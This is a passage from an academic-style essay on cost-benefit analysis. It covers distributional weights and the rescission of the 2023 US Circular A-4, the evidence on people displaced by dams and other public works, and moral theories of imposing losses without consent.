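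The experiment ended within a year, though sources disagree on the month. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, gives January 2025, while Febrizio and colleagues give February. President Trump signed an executive order on 31 January, published in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). In the text released by the White House, he told the budget director to revoke the 2023 circular and bring back the one from 2003. The director did so in a memorandum that the White House lists under 12 February, so February is the correct date for the rescission. Circular A-94, the companion guidance for federal programmes, had the same weights. The budget office revoked it on 8 April and reinstated the 1992 version, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No.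 A-94* (2025).

### Objections to the weights

The change of president explains the timing, but many specialists in cost-benefit analysis had opposed the weights from the start. Joseph Cordes, one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, objected that a weighted total mixes the question of whether a regulation's benefits exceed its costs with the question of whether both are distributed fairly. He would report the two separately and leave the weighing to politicians. In another of the reviews, *Advice on Guidance*, Blomquist similarly wanted the main estimate to use conventional market values.

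The Office of Management and Budget replied that every total uses weights, and it preferred to call the usual totals "traditionally weighted" because they give every dollar a weight of one. This seems correct, for the same reason that the unpaid compensation test fails to avoid comparing people. But Cordes still has a point about what a minister should see. A minister shown only the figure of minus £19 million would not see that the city gains more money than the valley loses. Showing the £10 million gain alongside it makes clear that the verdict depends on how much more a pound matters to a poor family. The British rules and the 2023 American rules both required the two figures.

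Cordes also finds the basis of the weights weak. He says the assumption that extra income is worth less to people who have more of it rests "more on subjective views of what seems reasonable" than on evidence, and need not hold from one person to the next. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank that welcomed the weights, instead regards ignoring this decline in value as an empirical flaw. As evidence for the decline, Acland points to studies of how people save and buy insurance. A homeowner who pays more for fire insurance than the average payout gives up money in good years to have it in a bad one, which suggests that a pound matters more to her when she is poor.

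Such evidence compares one woman's good years with her bad ones. To compare her with her neighbour, an analyst must also assume that the two are roughly alike, which evidence from insurance can't establish. Robbins raised this difficulty long ago, but it isn't a reason to prefer equal weights, because they also rest on a comparison between people, and a less plausible one.

Other critics object to the size of the weights. At the American ε of 1.4, a household on a third of the median income has a weight of about 4.7, and a household on ten times the median has a weight of about 0.04. A dollar lost by the poorer household therefore outweighs a hundred dollars lost by the richer one. The public would probably not endorse such a ratio, and elected governments do not tax as if they believed in it. Acland worries about a "tyranny of the poor", in which effects on the poorest people outweigh all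 others, and he and his late co-author David Greenberg proposed limits on the weights. Acland uses a maximum of 5 and a minimum of 0.2, and admits that these are arbitrary. About 85% of American households have incomes that give them weights between those limits.

Weighting can also correct for poverty twice. Analysts often put the same value on every life a regulation is expected to save, regardless of income. That already values a poor person's life at more than the person could pay to protect it, so a weight would add a second correction. The Office of Management and Budget warned agencies that values based on population averages may be "implicitly weighted already". The same would happen with the reservoir if the analyst valued the loss of a home at a national average instead of a figure from the valley.

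A more practical worry is that agencies may not know who bears a cost. Cordes gives the example of a rule that makes producers cut carbon emissions. The producers pay at first, but they may pass the cost on to workers as lower wages or to customers as higher prices. Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, point to modelling and data problems in the 2023 guidance. They suggest that agencies work with the National Science Foundation on model analyses for different types of regulation. Kip Viscusi, a co-author who had also been a peer reviewer, criticised the weights but wanted agencies to have to show how some regulations affect different groups. Supporters and critics of the weights agree on the need for such analysis, since agencies can't apply weights without knowing who loses.

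Acland thinks the data problems are manageable if analysts use survey records of individual households instead of broad income groups. Using household records can change the result considerably. Suppose half the valley's households live on 75% of the median income and half on 25%. A single weight based on the middle of the group, 50%, is the familiar 2.46. If the analyst calculates a weight for each household instead, the average is about 3.76, and the weighted loss rises from £49 million to £75 million. The poorest people in a valley are easy to miss in a group median, and they may be the landless, whose losses are also the hardest to price.

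### The case for using taxes instead

Many economists accept that a pound matters more to poor people but would correct for this through taxes and benefits rather than by weighting losses. With a weight of 2.46, an analyst would approve spending up to £24,600 of median households' money to spare one displaced family a loss of £10,000. If £10,000 in cash would fully make up for that loss, paying the family instead would save the other households up to £14,600. Rejecting the reservoir because of the weighted result gives up £10 million, even though a £200 tax on each city household would raise the £20 million needed to compensate the families.

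This is a good argument for paying compensation, but it does little to justify ignoring who loses when none will be paid. Payments through the tax system also depend on people's income rather than on what they lost to a project. If the government spread the £20 million across five million poorer households through ordinary benefits, each displaced family would receive £4.

Redistribution through regulations and redistribution through taxes both discourage work, so economists who favour taxes have to explain why regulations should be any more wasteful. Hemel (2024), in *Redistributive Regulations and Deadweight Loss*, explains how a regulation can discourage work without mentioning income. Suppose a safety rule makes new cars more expensive. Extra earnings now buy a little less, so some people work slightly less. Working less hardly hurts them, because they were roughly indifferent about the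 last hour of work, but they pay less tax. The lost revenue is a deadweight loss, meaning that some people lose it and nobody gains it.

Its size depends on how strongly people respond:

fall in taxable income (%) = elasticity of taxable income × fall in the share of extra earnings that people keep (%)

If a woman earns £50,000 and pays 40% tax on each additional pound, a regulation that works like one more percentage point of tax in effect cuts what she keeps of an extra pound from 60 pence to 59, a fall of about 1.7%. If the elasticity of taxable income is 0.25, her taxable income drops by about 0.4%, or £208, and the government loses £83 in tax. The regulation has shifted £500 away from her at a cost of £83. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why Hemel criticises the 2023 circular for letting agencies count the benefits of redistribution and leave out the deadweight loss.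 He doesn't reject weights, but he wants agencies that use them to count both.

Hemel also describes an exception that matters for displaced people. A rule that gave airline passengers more legroom would favour the tall, who on average earn more. But earning more doesn't make anyone taller, so the rule wouldn't change anyone's incentive to work. A reservoir is more like the legroom rule than the car rule. It takes people's homes because of where they live, and a family can't save its house by earning less. The comparison isn't perfect, because income affects where people can afford to live. Still, deadweight loss is a much weaker reason to ignore weights for a flooded village than for a small rise in the price of cars.

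### Low income and low wellbeing

The weights discussed so far do not give the badly off any special moral claim. They convert pounds into welfare and then count each unit of welfare equally, as a utilitarian would. Prioritarians think this doesn't go far enough. On their view, which the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in 1991, a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it, even when it adds the same amount to that person's welfare. A utilitarian adds up everyone's wellbeing, u. A prioritarian adds up g(u), where g rises more and more slowly as wellbeing increases. The weight on a pound then has two parts:

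prioritarian weight = value of one more unit of wellbeing to society, g′(u) × wellbeing that one more pound brings, u′(y)

Suppose the reservoir displaces two women. The first woman's rating of her life falls from 9 out of 10 to 7, and the second's falls from 4 to 2. Each loses two points, so on a utilitarian view the losses are equal. If g is the square root, the second woman's loss counts for about 1.7 times as much. She may be the richer of the two but have a painful illness, in which case an analyst who looks only at income would give her loss the smaller weight.

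Wellbeing is harder to measure than income, and a score out of 10 is a crude measure. No study of saving or insurance can show how quickly g should flatten, because that is a moral choice. Utilitarians object that prioritarians will sometimes prevent a smaller harm instead of a larger one. If g is the square root, a fall from 4 to 2 counts for more than a fall from 9 to 6, although the second person loses more. Prioritarians accept this and regard it as the reason for their view.

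### Poor people and people without a voice

Neither kind of weight depends on whether the people affected had any say. A poor valley whose residents voted for a reservoir gets the same weight of 2.46 as one whose residents were never consulted. This often does little harm, because the groups that planners push aside tend to be poor, so a weight for poverty helps them anyway. But some people who have no say are not poor. The Child Benefit scheme wrongly suspended payments to people with steady jobs. If such a claimant's household earned the national median, a weighted analysis would have given the loss no extra weight.

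Losses to people not yet born can get an even lower weight. If incomes grow by 2% a year for 60 years, people will be more than three times as rich as today, and at an ε of 1.3 each pound they lose has a weight of about 0.21. The wealth effect in the discount rate already makes much the same adjustment, so an analyst should not make it twice. Either way, losses to the people least able to object count for less because officials expect those people to be richer.

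Living people without a voice can also lose from the weights. If the valley's households earned the national median, their weight would be 1 and the reservoir would pass by £10 million, just as it does without weighting. If they earned one and a half times the median, weighting would reduce their counted loss from £20 million to £11.8 million, even if nobody had asked them about the reservoir.

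## What happened to people resettled for public works?

The £10,000 losses in the reservoir example are invented. To estimate a real loss, officials need to know how displaced families live five or ten years later. Sociologists and anthropologists have studied this since at least the 1960s in research on involuntary resettlement, in which a government moves people from their homes or land for a project they have no right to refuse. The people in these studies usually end up poorer.

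### How many people have had to move?

Michael Cernea, the sociologist who wrote the World Bank's first resettlement policy, gives the best-known estimate for India in his half of Cernea and Kanbur. He writes that development projects there displaced more than 20 million people between 1950 and 1980 and left 75% of them worse off. The figures are estimates from a 1989 study by Fernandes, Das and Rao. Other totals differ a good deal. Duflo and Pande, in *Dams*, report a range of 16 million to 40 million for Indian dams alone.

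The range is wide partly because nobody has a reliable average for the number of people displaced per dam. The World Commission on Dams, an international inquiry that reported in 2000, estimated an average of 31,340 for India, while a World Bank study from the mid-1990s estimated 13,000. India has over 4,000 large dams, so these averages imply totals of 125 million and 52 million, both above the top of the range. The averages probably come from dams that were big enough to attract researchers. A total between 16 million and 40 million would mean only 4,000 to 10,000 people per dam.

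Cernea puts the number of people displaced by public works in China between 1950 and 2000 at 40 to 45 million. Dams and other water projects displaced more than 20 million of them. Chinese researchers estimate that officials resettled about a third of these people well, a third "so-and-so" and a third "not well".

The worldwide figure is the least certain. Cernea, in *IRR*, estimates that development projects displaced about 10 million people a year in the 1980s and 1990s, and about 15 million a year in the 2000s. He based the earlier figure on World Bank and other data on dams, roads and urban development. That figure is hard to reconcile with the national ones. According to Migration Information Source's *Minimizing Development-Induced Displacement*, projects displaced 13.6 million people in China in the 1990s and about 25 million in India over fifty years. That comes to less than 2 million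 a year for two countries with more than a third of the world's population. Either the national counts leave out many people, perhaps those who lose their homes to roads and slum clearance, or the worldwide figure is too high.

The people displaced by even a single famous dam are difficult to count. The 1991 resettlement plan for China's Three Gorges Dam expected to displace 725,000 people. *Putting a Price-Tag on Humanity* (Maldonado, 2009) gives 1.4 million by 2007, while *Project-induced displacement and resettlement* (Vanclay, 2017) gives 1.13 million. Both figures are far higher than the number the planners had planned for.

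### How displacement makes people poor

Cernea compared field studies from many countries and found that displaced people tend to become poor in the same ways. His Impoverishment Risks and Reconstruction model lists eight risks: landlessness, joblessness, homelessness, marginalisation, food insecurity, illness and death, loss of common property, and the break-up of communities.

For farmers, the worst loss is usually their land, because they live on what they grow and sell. If they receive new land, it is often smaller or less fertile. After the Kiambere hydropower project in Kenya, the average farm shrank from 13 hectares to 6, maize yields per hectare fell by 68%, and family income fell by 82%. Farm labourers and craftsmen who never owned land lose their employers and customers instead. Building a dam may give them work for a few years, but those jobs end when it is finished. Many families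 also struggle to rebuild their houses with the compensation they get for the old ones. At the Foum-Gleita irrigation project in Mauritania, only 200 of 881 displaced families managed to rebuild. The rest lived precariously for two years or longer, in tents or under tarpaulins.

Cernea uses "marginalisation" to mean a slide down the social and economic scale, as when a middling farmer becomes a smallholder or a shopkeeper's business shrinks until he is poor. This can start before anyone moves. When people heard that the Yacyretá dam, on the border of Argentina and Paraguay, would displace them, shops stopped giving them credit. Landlords evicted tenants, hoping to collect the relocation benefits themselves (Koenig 2002, *Toward local development and mitigating impoverishment in development-induced displacement and resettlement*).

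Resettled families run short of food because they leave their crops behind and need years to bring new fields into production. Crowding, stress and dirty water make people ill, and a reservoir can also spread disease. Around the Akosombo reservoir in Ghana, the prevalence of schistosomiasis, an infection caught from parasites in fresh water, rose from 1.8% before resettlement to 75% among adults living by the lake.

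Families also lose access to forests, pastures and rivers that nobody owned individually. Near the Rengali dam in India, every family had access to common grazing land before the move, but fewer than a quarter did afterwards. And when officials scatter a village, its people lose the relatives and neighbours who used to lend them money or help with the harvest. The risks make one another worse. A family without land depends on wages, and if the earner falls sick, the relatives who would have lent them money may live too far away to help.

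Cernea wants planners to use the model to prevent the harms it predicts. They would check a project for each risk in advance and prepare a remedy, such as replacement land for people who would lose theirs. The model is a useful checklist, but it doesn't include the likelihood of each risk, and researchers have studied failed resettlements much more than successful ones. Koenig adds that theories of resettlement rely too heavily on cases involving dams and pay too little attention to who holds power.

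### What dams did to Indian districts

Field studies of villages displaced by a dam can't easily show what would have happened without it. Comparing places with and without dams isn't much better, because governments may build dams where farming is already promising. The economists Esther Duflo and Rohini Pande used the slope of rivers to deal with this problem.

An irrigation dam works best on a gently sloping river. The water has to run down to the fields by itself, but fast water would erode the canals. Very steep rivers suit hydroelectric dams. Duflo and Pande found that districts had more dams where rivers fell by 1.5% to 3%, fewer where they fell by 3% to 6%, and more again above 6%. Since slopes don't change from year to year, the two economists combined them with the pace of dam building:

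predicted dams in a district = effect of its river slopes × (all dams in India that year × its state's share of them in 1970)

They used only this predicted part of dam building, which does not depend on how well a district was doing, to estimate a and b in

rural poverty = a × dams in the district + b × dams upstream + lasting differences between districts + that year's conditions in the state

The full calculation also adjusts for differences such as altitude and river length. The method works if, without dams, the gap between districts with gently sloping rivers and districts with flat ones would have changed the same way in states with many dams in 1970 as in states with few.

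Duflo and Pande found that each extra dam raised crop production in a downstream district by about 0.34% and lowered the share of rural households in poverty by 0.15 percentage points. In the dam's own district, production did not clearly rise, and the poverty share rose by 0.77 points. The average dam has 1.75 districts downstream, so the downstream reductions add up to about 0.26 points, a third of the increase in the dam's own district. Dams also protected downstream harvests against poor rains. They made harvests in their own districts more vulnerable, probably because officials often restrict water use upstream in dry years so that the reservoir fills.

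Poverty rose only about half as much in districts where farmers, rather than landlords, had been responsible for the land tax under British rule. Duflo and Pande suspect that people in those districts are better at organising to demand compensation. If that's right, having a voice reduces the loss itself, whether or not it changes the loss's moral weight.

The poverty results are less secure than the farming results because they rest on surveys from only five years between 1973 and 1999. When Duflo and Pande allowed poverty to follow different long-term trends in districts that suited dams, the estimate for the dam's own district dropped from 0.77 to 0.25, with a margin of error too wide to rule out zero. They also couldn't measure benefits that spread across a whole state. In their 2005 working paper, they called large dams "marginally cost-effective". In the published article, they instead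 say that judging cost-effectiveness would require many assumptions.

None of these figures measures what happened to the displaced people. The average district had 1.5 million people in 1991, and Duflo and Pande had no data on which parts a reservoir had flooded or a canal had reached. Their estimate for a dam's own district therefore combines displaced families with farmers whose land became waterlogged, farmers who got canal water, and villagers whom the dam barely affected. If the 0.77-point increase applied to everyone in the district, it would mean about 11,500 more poor people. A dam displaces a similar number, so perhaps most of the displaced became poor, but if they were poor already, the dam must have impoverished their neighbours.

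### Sardar Sarovar and the Morse review

The Sardar Sarovar dam, which flooded Bava Mahariya's village, shows how little planners may know about the people they move. The World Bank lent $450 million for the project in 1985, five years after adopting its first resettlement policy. River Resource Hub's *New Independent Review Documents Failure of Narmada River Dam*, from opponents of the project, estimates that it would displace more than 300,000 people.

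As criticism grew, the Bank's president set up an independent review in June 1991. Himal Southasian's *Executive directors do not heed independent review* calls the review unprecedented. Bradford Morse, a former head of the United Nations Development Programme, led it with Thomas Berger, a Canadian lawyer. During the review, Human Rights Watch (1992) described what looked like an increasingly repressive campaign by the state governments to stop opponents from organising in the villages.

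Morse and Berger delivered their report on 18 June 1992. The World Bank's *Morse Commission and Environmental Defense Fund Press Conferences* (1992), an internal memo from the next day, records Morse's overall criticism that building the dam had taken priority over people and the environment. He said that nobody had properly consulted those affected, and that the project had gone ahead without the data needed to assess what people required or how much environmental damage to expect. Without such data, anyone doing a cost-benefit analysis of the dam could only guess at one of its largest costs.

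The Government of Gujarat, the state that stood to gain most from the water, replied in August with *No Cancelling Tomorrow* (1992). It dismissed the review's findings as misperceptions and conjecture, and objected that stopping the dam would condemn millions of people who were waiting for its benefits. The first complaint is hard to accept from a party with so much at stake. The second is stronger, because many people in dry parts of Gujarat did need water, and they had no seat on the review either.

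In September, Bank staff sent the executive directors a paper on what to do next. Morse and Berger protested in a letter to the Bank's president that the paper ignored or misrepresented their main findings (Independent Review, 1992). The Bank still decided to continue the loan and to review resettlement again in April 1993 (Down To Earth, *World Bank to continue aid*, 2015). India gave up the rest of the loan in March 1993, before that review was due, and finished the dam without the Bank.

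### A resettlement that went comparatively well

Officials had tried to plan resettlement properly long before Sardar Sarovar. In 1948, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, told people whom the Hirakud dam would displace, "If you are to suffer, you should suffer in the interest of the country." The authorities meant to be generous and to have new settlements ready well before the flooding, but only 11% of the displaced chose to live in them. Koenig reports that the planners seemed to know little about rural life.

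Resettlement for the Shuikou dam in south-eastern China went better. Farmland was so scarce that officials could not replace what the reservoir flooded, so they paid for machinery to cut terraces into unproductive hillsides. They planted orchards on the terraces several years before the move, and the trees were close to bearing fruit when the farmers arrived. The project created about 3,500 hectares of orchards and nearly 700 hectares of tea, along with bamboo and timber. These supported about 19,700 people, although their farmland had shrunk from about 650 square metres per person to 210. Many of the others found jobs in new businesses, transport or services. Families also gained about 25 square metres of living space on average.

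These figures come from the World Bank, which helped pay for the project and so had an interest in its success. They indicate that incomes from the new crops exceeded the plan's forecast, but not that everyone was better off than before. Even so, Shuikou differed from most resettlements in ways that probably mattered. Officials created new sources of income in advance and paid communities for commonly held property. Chinese law required them to negotiate with both whole communities and individual families.

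Participation does not guarantee that people will be satisfied. When Quebec planned the James Bay hydroelectric project in the 1970s, anthropologists at McGill University insisted on working in partnership with the Cree, the Indigenous people whose land it affected. Richard Salisbury, one of the anthropologists, judged the outcome a success, but one Cree chief said the Cree had wanted the best of both worlds and got the worst.

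### Does compensation repair the loss?

At Shuikou, the authorities did much more than pay compensation. Most governments rely on compensation, though the compensation test doesn't require them to pay it. Cernea regards full compensation as a right but doesn't think it can restore people's livelihoods.

Part of the problem is that officials compensate only for losses they have recorded, which often leaves out untitled fields and shared pasture. They also tend to undervalue the losses they do record. People affected by Pakistan's Chashma irrigation project said the authorities had valued their land and other assets at between a tenth and half of the market rate. Even a fair price can be too little to buy new land, because hundreds of families with cash look for land at the same time and push prices up.

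Late payment makes this worse. A family can't buy new land while it waits, and may have to spend the money on food when the payment comes. Corrupt officials sometimes take a share. The head of the household can also fail to share the money with the rest of the family. When the Kariba dam displaced villagers in what is now Zambia, many men spent compensation they had received on behalf of their wives and children.

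Maldonado looked for such problems in 50 projects in Africa, Asia and Latin America, most of which displaced people between 1997 and 2007.

| What Maldonado found | Share of the 50 projects |
|---|---|
| Some compensation for lost assets | 92% |
| Some compensation for common property | 50% |
| Late payment | 56% |
| Major problems with undervalued assets | 56% |
| Poor communication with the people affected | 54% |
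| Faulty data on who was affected | 42% |
| A significant share of the project's benefits for the displaced | 10% |

She relied on documents from development banks, companies and campaigners, and did not pick the projects at random, so the percentages may not hold for resettlement in general. But they suggest that failing to pay at all is no longer the main problem. Nearly all the projects paid something for lost assets, but more than half of them paid late.

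How much compensation people receive can depend on how hard they resist. In 2002, the Mexican government offered farmers in San Salvador Atenco a low price for 3,000 hectares it wanted for an airport. After police arrested their leaders, the farmers took fifteen officials hostage. The government then raised its offer about sevenfold. The farmers still refused, and the government cancelled the airport. The land had not changed in those few days, so at least one of the two prices must have been badly wrong. Cernea concludes that such valuations are largely arbitrary.

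Some losses would remain even if the authorities paid the right amount on time. A displaced woman can buy another house, but she still loses the neighbours who looked after her children, because they have had to move elsewhere too. Cernea recommends moving the village together because this would preserve many more of these ties than paying each family separately.

Families also lose time. Suppose that incomes in the region grow by 3% a year, and that a displaced family needs five years to get back to its old income. If its income then grows at the same 3%, it stays five years behind its former neighbours for good:

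lasting gap = 1 − 1 ÷ 1.03⁵ ≈ 14%

The family's income would have to grow by about 4.5% a year to catch up within another ten years. Replacing its old fields and tools won't be enough, because those supported only the old rate of growth.

### Investment and a share of the benefits

Cernea's remedy is to invest in displaced people's new livelihoods as well as compensating them for the old ones. Governments already do this for people who move voluntarily. In a study for the World Bank, John Eriksen compared voluntary and involuntary resettlement in 18 projects in Ghana, Brazil, India, China and Indonesia. The volunteers kept or sold what they owned at home and often received free land, tools, training and tax holidays too. People forced to move got compensation for their losses but no additional investment. The volunteers did better, and not only because of the money. People who choose to move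 are probably also keener and better prepared, but that hardly justifies giving less to people who had no choice.

*The Economics of Involuntary Resettlement* (Cernea 1999) argues that the necessary money could come partly from the project itself. Displaced people would receive a share of its benefits, such as part of the revenue from a dam's electricity or water. Cernea compares people who give up their land to investors, who would expect a return. In India there was room to collect more, because the farmers who gained from dams paid so little for their water that the charges often didn't cover the upkeep of the canals.

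Governments usually answer that they can't afford to help displaced people recover. This may sometimes be true, but it weakens the case for the project. If the gains are too small to pay for that recovery, the winners could not have compensated the losers, and the project fails the compensation test.

Benefit-sharing makes displaced people depend on the project's success. According to the Gujarat government's account, the Morse review expected Sardar Sarovar to run short of water. If it had, families with only a share of its revenue would have been paid too little for the land they lost. A share of the benefits should therefore come on top of a guaranteed payment, as Cernea intends. Few projects have tried benefit-sharing, so there is little evidence yet on how well it works.

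### The World Bank's rules and its record

The World Bank drew up its first resettlement policy after disasters such as the Sobradinho dam in Brazil, which displaced 70,000 people with no organised resettlement. The goal of the 1980 policy was to restore people's incomes and improve them if possible. By 1990 the goal was to improve incomes "or at least" restore them, and a revised policy in 2001 called for enough investment to let displaced people share in a project's benefits. Cernea complains that the Bank kept raising its goals without requiring borrowers to set aside the money to meet them.

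The Bank's current standard, adopted in 2016 and in effect since 2018, covers restrictions on land use as well as loss of land. Vanclay says that the new standards also aim to improve the living conditions of vulnerable people, but that governments and companies do not always follow international standards. He summarizes the evaluations as showing that resettlement usually leaves people worse off. He was writing before the current standard took effect, so this is evidence about the earlier rules. Koenig, writing about those rules in 2002, thought they had improved results, for instance by making planners avoid unnecessary moves and pay more attention to secure access to land.

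Better rules at the Bank can't help people displaced by projects it doesn't finance. Some private lenders follow similar standards, but Cernea observes that governments require a resettlement plan far less often when they pay for a project themselves.

### When some poor people still lose

Even if a government did everything Cernea asks, some poor people would probably still lose, as Kanbur warned, but cancelling the project would keep other people poor. Distributional weights would show the remaining losses but not remove this dilemma, because the project could still pass unless the analyst gave infinite weight to a single poor person's loss. Cernea considers it untenable to ban all projects that displace people, and Kanbur calls the dilemma "inescapable" (Cernea and Kanbur).

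There is a dilemma only if the project helps the poor. Kanbur quotes the writer Arundhati Roy, who argues that big dams do more harm than good and go ahead because politicians, officials and builders profit from them. If she is right about a particular dam, the government should not build it. Duflo and Pande's main estimates suggest that the average Indian dam pushed about three people into poverty for each person it lifted out downstream, assuming the districts have similar populations. Their figures are too uncertain to settle the matter, but they are a reason to check who benefits before accepting that some poor people must lose so that others can gain.

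For the remaining cases, Kanbur proposes general safety nets. These permanent schemes would support anyone whose income falls too low, whatever the reason, with different arrangements for small farmers, landless labourers and informal workers in cities. A labourer whose employer's fields were flooded would not have to prove that he had owned anything or that he lost his job because of the dam. This would help many of the people compensation misses, including those nobody identified as losers beforehand.

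A safety net prevents destitution but leaves much of the loss in place. The valley family's income falls from £15,000 to £5,000 in the year it moves. If the state tops up every income to £8,000, the family receives £3,000 and still has £7,000 less than before. Cernea welcomes safety nets but doubts that they and compensation together would restore livelihoods without investment. Kanbur himself says that neither can be perfect, and he asks what other disciplines would do about the poor people who still lose.

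They might question whether the two groups of poor people are in the same position. If the government builds the dam, it makes the displaced families poorer by taking their land. If it doesn't, the families downstream stay poor, but the government has taken nothing from them.

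## When is it wrong to impose a cost without consent?

Moral theories differ on how much it matters whether a government makes people poorer by taking their land or merely leaves them poor. They also differ on how large a benefit must be to justify taking a family's home.

To test the theories, consider one of the 2,000 displaced households in the reservoir example. It would accept no less than £10,000 to leave its home, but nobody has asked it or will pay it, while each of 100,000 city households would gain £300. If everyone has the same income, distributional weights make no difference and the net gain is £10 million. The theories then differ only on whether that gain justifies displacing the household without consent or compensation.

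### Adding up everyone's losses

A utilitarian believes that only people's wellbeing matters in the end, and that equal losses matter equally, whoever bears them. If the right decision is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, the government should build the reservoir. The household can't object that officials ignored its loss, because they counted the full £10,000. Nor can it object that the government would be taking something from it, because to a utilitarian, a city family without water is just as badly off whether or not someone took the water away.

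A utilitarian still has good reasons to consult the household. Officials may learn that they have underestimated its loss. People also resent being ignored, and officials who get used to ignoring them will make worse decisions. These reasons all concern consequences, so if officials already knew the size of the loss and a consultation would only cause delay, a utilitarian would see nothing wrong with skipping it.

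*Benefit-Cost Analysis As A Source Of Information About Welfare* (Railton, 1990) gives the example of a government that saves money by deceiving the public about the health effects of a toxin. No analyst would consider this option. A utilitarian would explain this refusal by the overall harm such deception does, while a Kantian would forbid the deception even if it did more good than harm.

### The separateness of persons

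People often accept a loss now for a larger gain later, as when they have a tooth filled. Utilitarians treat society in much the same way, as though a household's loss and a city's gain belonged to one person. John Rawls objected in 1971 that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that no such combined person exists, and that using one person for the benefit of others "uses him and benefits the others".

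Their premise is that a gain makes up for a loss only if it goes to the person who bears the loss. The city's water goes to other people, so it doesn't make up for the household's loss, however many people benefit. The reservoir may still be right, but the £10 million total can't justify it to the household. The government owes the household some further reason, and Rawls and Nozick disagreed about what that could be.

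Rawls thought that society's main institutions should allow inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. He didn't intend this as a test for individual projects, but a law that let governments flood poor valleys without payment would probably fail it. Nozick thought that rights limit what anyone may do, even for a good end, so the government needs the household's permission. This gives very strong protection to a family with a deed to its land, but much less to a landless labourer whose employer agrees to sell, since nobody takes anything the labourer owns.

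The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson makes the same objection to the way experts assess risks. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), he describes a polluting factory whose economic benefits to Sweden as a whole outweigh the total risk to health. Its neighbours bear all of that risk but receive only a small share of the benefits, and the standard calculation does not include this imbalance.

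*Seven Myths of Risk*, an earlier talk by Hansson (2000), contrasts risk analysis with the Pareto rule in economics. Under the Pareto rule, no one may take a rich man's money to help a poor woman unless he agrees, but risk analysis allows him to expose her to danger against her will if he gains enough from it. Hansson somewhat overstates the contrast, because economists who rely on the compensation test also weigh one person's gain against another's loss. That leaves the poor woman worse off, since neither method then protects her.

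### Comparing complaints one by one

In his 1998 theory, T. M. Scanlon tries to say what would justify the reservoir to the household. In his view, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Whether a person can reasonably reject a principle depends on how heavily it would burden her, compared with how heavily the alternatives would burden each of the other people. Scanlon compares individuals' complaints one at a time, without adding them together.

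Scanlon's best-known example concerns Jones, a worker at a television station who is trapped under equipment and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. A utilitarian would have to leave him there if enough people were watching. Scanlon would free him however many viewers there were, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as Jones's.

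The household is in a similar position. It would lose £10,000 under a principle that let governments flood homes without compensation whenever the total gain exceeded the loss. If governments rejected that principle and cancelled the reservoir, each city household would miss out on £300. The flooded household's complaint is more than thirty times as large as any city household's, and adding a million more city households wouldn't change that.

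This doesn't have to stop the reservoir, because the city could pay full compensation. That would cost each city household at most £200, so the displaced household can reasonably reject a reservoir without compensation. It is much less clear that the household can reasonably reject one with full compensation.

Comparing complaints one by one doesn't always protect the displaced. Suppose the reservoir would save the life of one child who would otherwise die from dirty water. Her complaint is stronger than any household's complaint about losing its home, so this method would let the government flood 2,000 homes, or even 200,000, to save her. Most people would probably want the number of homes to count at some point. Scanlon lets numbers decide between equally serious complaints, and considered letting them count when complaints are close in seriousness. But that requires judging which complaints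 are close, and losing a home may not be close enough to losing a life.

### Means and side effects

Many philosophers think it is harder to justify harming people as a means to an end than harming them as a side effect. This idea, known as the doctrine of double effect, goes back to Thomas Aquinas. One rough test is whether the plan would work just as well if the victims weren't there. The reservoir would, because an empty valley holds as much water as an inhabited one. The planners evict the household deliberately, but they do it to remove an obstacle. The philosopher Warren Quinn argued in 1989 that this is easier to justify than making use of the victims, though it still needs a strong justification.

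The same test applies to Child Benefit. HMRC gained nothing from suspending eligible claimants and would have preferred to suspend only fraudulent ones. If it had suspended innocent people to frighten others into honesty, it would have used them as a means, and even a large saving would hardly have excused it.

A harder case comes from Chandler, Arizona, where residents protested in 2018 against trials of self-driving taxis. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, quote a father whose son was nearly hit. He had heard that the cars needed real-world experience, but said, "I do not want to be their real-world mistake." The company used the residents' exposure to risk as a means, because it needed to test its cars on streets with people on them. Any injury would have been a side effect, because it would not have served the company's purpose.

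The reservoir isn't an entirely clear case either, because the planners need the household's land, though not the household itself. That may make little difference for a family that would happily sell at the right price. But the Yavapai called their land their mother, so taking it for a dam would come much closer to using them.

### Prospects beforehand and losses afterwards

The household's loss is certain, but many public decisions impose a small risk on many people. Contractualists who compare complaints one by one disagree about how to measure them in these cases. Some consider each person's prospects beforehand, so a one-in-a-thousand risk of death gives someone only a weak complaint. Others consider the loss that the victims eventually suffer, which is just as large however unlikely it was.

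Suppose that a lottery again decides which 2,000 of the 102,000 households must move. Each household has about a 2% chance of losing £10,000 and a 98% chance of gaining £300, so it can expect to gain £98 on average. The lottery is acceptable to everyone if we judge it by their prospects, even without compensation. But if we judge it by results, 2,000 households have each lost £10,000 so that others could gain £300, and their complaint is as strong as if officials had chosen their valley.

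When everyone faces the same risk, judging a policy by each person's prospects gives the same answer as adding up gains and losses, because each person's prospects are good whenever the expected total is. Appealing to the separateness of persons then protects nobody. But officials planning a reservoir know which valley they will flood. A household there faces a certain loss, so its complaint is equally strong whether the plan is judged by prospects or by outcomes.

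Its prospects are clear, but other people's can be hard to define. As a recipient of Child Benefit, Sharna Vincent had about a 0.2% risk of a wrongful suspension, but her risk was far higher given that she had booked a flight and not taken it. Her trip was due well before the rollout, so she was a statistical victim partly because nobody had checked. Judging by prospects may even give officials a reason not to check, since a risk looks small and evenly spread as long as nobody knows who will lose.

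Judging complaints by people's prospects can also lead to more deaths, as one of Hansson's examples shows. Only one repairman can stop a gas leak at a chemical factory, and he has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion afterwards. If the factory releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending him in would cause 0.9 deaths on average, and releasing the gas would cause ten. If we judge by prospects, the repairman has by far the strongest complaint, so the factory should release the gas. If we judge by results, he and a neighbour who dies have equal complaints, and the larger number of deaths from releasing the gas is a reason to send him.

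Hansson claims only that a rational manager may refuse to send the repairman, to avoid treating one person unfairly and infringing his rights. Whether the repairman volunteered would matter a great deal. The manager could ask him in a minute, but would not have time to ask 10,000 neighbours before the factory exploded.

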